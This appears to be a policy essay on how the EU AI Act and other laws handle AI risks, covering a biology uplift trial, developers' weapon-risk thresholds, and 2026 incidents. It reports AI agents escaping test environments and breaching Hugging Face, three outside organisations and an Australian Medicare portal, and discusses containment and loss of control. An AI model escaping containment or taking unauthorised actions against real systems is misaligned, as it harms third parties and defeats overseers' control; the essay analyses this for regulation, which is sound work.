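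The trial is better evidence that written tests overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory. Leading models were already outscoring experts on some biology tests, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants with access to models also had a lower opinion of them in the eighth week than in the second. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots found a similar gap between the models' medical knowledge and what people gained from using them.

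The result may not hold for later models or more skilled users. Participants had trouble when models gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models that specialise in biology make fewer such errors. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people may get better at using these tools. Someone with training could also recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, the trial provided a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

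Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the lower for help with known kinds of weapon and the higher for help with new kinds. By September 2026, it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the company's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November, it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

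Anthropic's decision does not contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, which measured what novices achieved with models from mid-2025. Anthropic was deciding what precautions to take with a model about a year newer. Waiting for proof would have been hard, because the trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months after it ended. But the decision is not a measurement of the model's danger, since Anthropic wrote the threshold and judged for itself that the model had reached it.

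European officials speak more firmly about cyber-attacks. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in a July 2026 speech, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that advanced AI can produce a working attack on a software flaw in minutes or hours, for a fraction of what human experts cost. She added that a major flaw can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market, a price that keeps many would-be attackers out.

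Virkkunen did not name a model in that speech, but Anthropic's Mythos had already raised questions about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, as Agence Europe reported in June. Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. According to Uuk, the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November argued that the latest models, led by Mythos, had become dangerously capable of carrying out cyber-attacks. None of these statements includes test results. The breaches of 2026 are firmer evidence because they affected real organisations.

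### Harm during testing

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. The following week OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models had turned to Hugging Face for help in completing a test of their cybersecurity abilities, as the German broadcaster DW explains.

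Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

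Such accidents have also happened in government testing. Schwab and colleagues report that, in ten test runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

Rules about uses help little in the cases that arose from testing. No customer had chosen a purpose for the agents, and Annex III does not list taking a cybersecurity test as a high-risk use. The laboratory could be called a deployer because it was running the system under its own authority, but that would not make the use high-risk. Hugging Face was not a customer for the test, so it could not have received a warning through instructions or a contract.

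The European Commission has therefore turned to the model rules. According to Cornelißen, its spokesman said in September that it was time for the companies to "get their house in order". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

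Virkkunen said the AI Office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control and whether people can still monitor new models.

According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by early December and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

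### Does the AI Act apply before release?

The Commission may not have a case, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market or a system into service. In October, legal experts doubted that the Act could cover breaches that happened during tests.

But the exemption may not cover every model involved in the Hugging Face breach. The business association Digital SME points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. OpenAI therefore already had a duty to secure that model and report serious incidents. An exemption for testing before release seems unlikely to cover a model after its release. If an unreleased model was responsible for the escape, though, OpenAI could argue that the exemption still covered that model.

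Companies often use a new model in their own work before selling it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers this internal use. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service, to deployers based in the EU, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. Any of these provisions might cover a company that uses its own system.

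Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that Article 2(8) exempts only the period before a company deploys a system, internally or externally. On this reading, the Act applies once a laboratory lets its programmers use an unreleased agent for daily work, but not while it is still testing the agent's abilities. This matters a lot for laboratories that use unreleased models to build their successors. It would help the Commission less with the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing.

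The argument is also easier to make for systems than for models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research or development. *Recital 97* exempts a company's own model from the general duties on models if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A laboratory would therefore struggle to use this exemption to keep its most capable models outside the Act, though it could still argue that it was only doing research on them.

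According to Stanciuc, the people who described the Commission's plans to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, so the Commission could ask a company that releases a model how it had assessed the chance of an escape during testing. Expecting that question might make laboratories more careful. But any fine would come after the harm, and the Commission might never ask about a model that stayed in the laboratory.

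California's law is clearer on this point, because it explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the reported harm from these breaches falls far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Neither California's law nor the EU's would have ensured that Australia heard about the Medicare breach sooner. They require providers to report serious incidents to authorities in California or the EU, but not to a foreign government whose systems a provider's agent has entered.

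### Defending the targets

Someone who prefers to regulate uses can accept all this and still place the main defence outside the model. An attack does harm only at its target, and an organisation that repairs a flaw is protected against everyone who might exploit it, including human hackers and attackers using models whose makers ignore European law. A safeguard in one laboratory's model doesn't stop an attacker from using a rival's. The organisation can also repair the flaw without the context that a model lacks when deciding whether to refuse a request.

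Hugging Face's experience partly supports this. It detected the intrusion independently, before it knew who had made the agent or why the agent was there. But the agent had already got in, and it carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

The biology trial also offers some support, since most novices failed at the practical work with or without a model. Controls on materials and equipment might therefore stop many people, whatever advice they get from a chatbot. The trial can't show how many, because it gave participants the materials.

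Virkkunen says the EU's immediate priority is to find and fix the most critical software flaws faster. She relies mainly on cybersecurity laws for essential services, banks and digital products, and on a new campaign to help maintainers of widely used open-source software. These laws share the reasoning behind use-based regulation because they depend on what an organisation does and what would happen if it failed. But they protect the target of an attack, while Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, regulates the organisation that uses the AI and would not protect those targets on its own.

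The best answer from supporters of capability-based rules is that such defences cannot be ready in time. Suppose a new model can turn a known flaw into a working attack in two hours, and 10,000 organisations use the affected program. If half of those still exposed install the fix each week, 5,000 are exposed after one week and 625 after four. Any one of these is enough for an attacker. The laboratory could protect all 10,000 for a time by delaying the model's release.

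Public defences move more slowly than that. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the main directive on cybersecurity, known as NIS2, into national law, and in July 2026 Virkkunen was still stressing that they urgently needed to implement it. The Commission planned to open a platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026 and to have more capacity to evaluate models by 2027, by which time attackers may have had a model with the new ability for months.

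This answer is convincing for the period just after a new ability appears, but delay helps only if defenders use it. If a rival releases an equally capable model six months later, organisations have six months to make repairs, provided somebody tells them what to repair. The Commission is drawing up a blueprint for giving selected organisations access to advanced models for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's offer to ENISA shows how that could begin. Someone must first measure what the model can do, a job suited to rules for models. Thousands of organisations must then use the time to protect themselves, which is better handled through rules for hospitals, banks and software makers.

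The case for acting early is stronger for biological weapons than for software attacks, because a new vaccine takes months at best, while a software company can send out a repair within hours. But the evidence that current models make a biological attack more likely is weaker, so a regulator has to decide how much to delay useful research because of a danger that nobody has measured well.

But delaying a release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it during a test of the kind of ability that the EU's Code requires companies to measure. More tests of dangerous abilities mean more chances of an accident, unless the rules also cover how a laboratory contains a model during tests. The Commission has now asked whether companies' test environments are secure enough, but it had no power to demand an answer until August, after the breaches.
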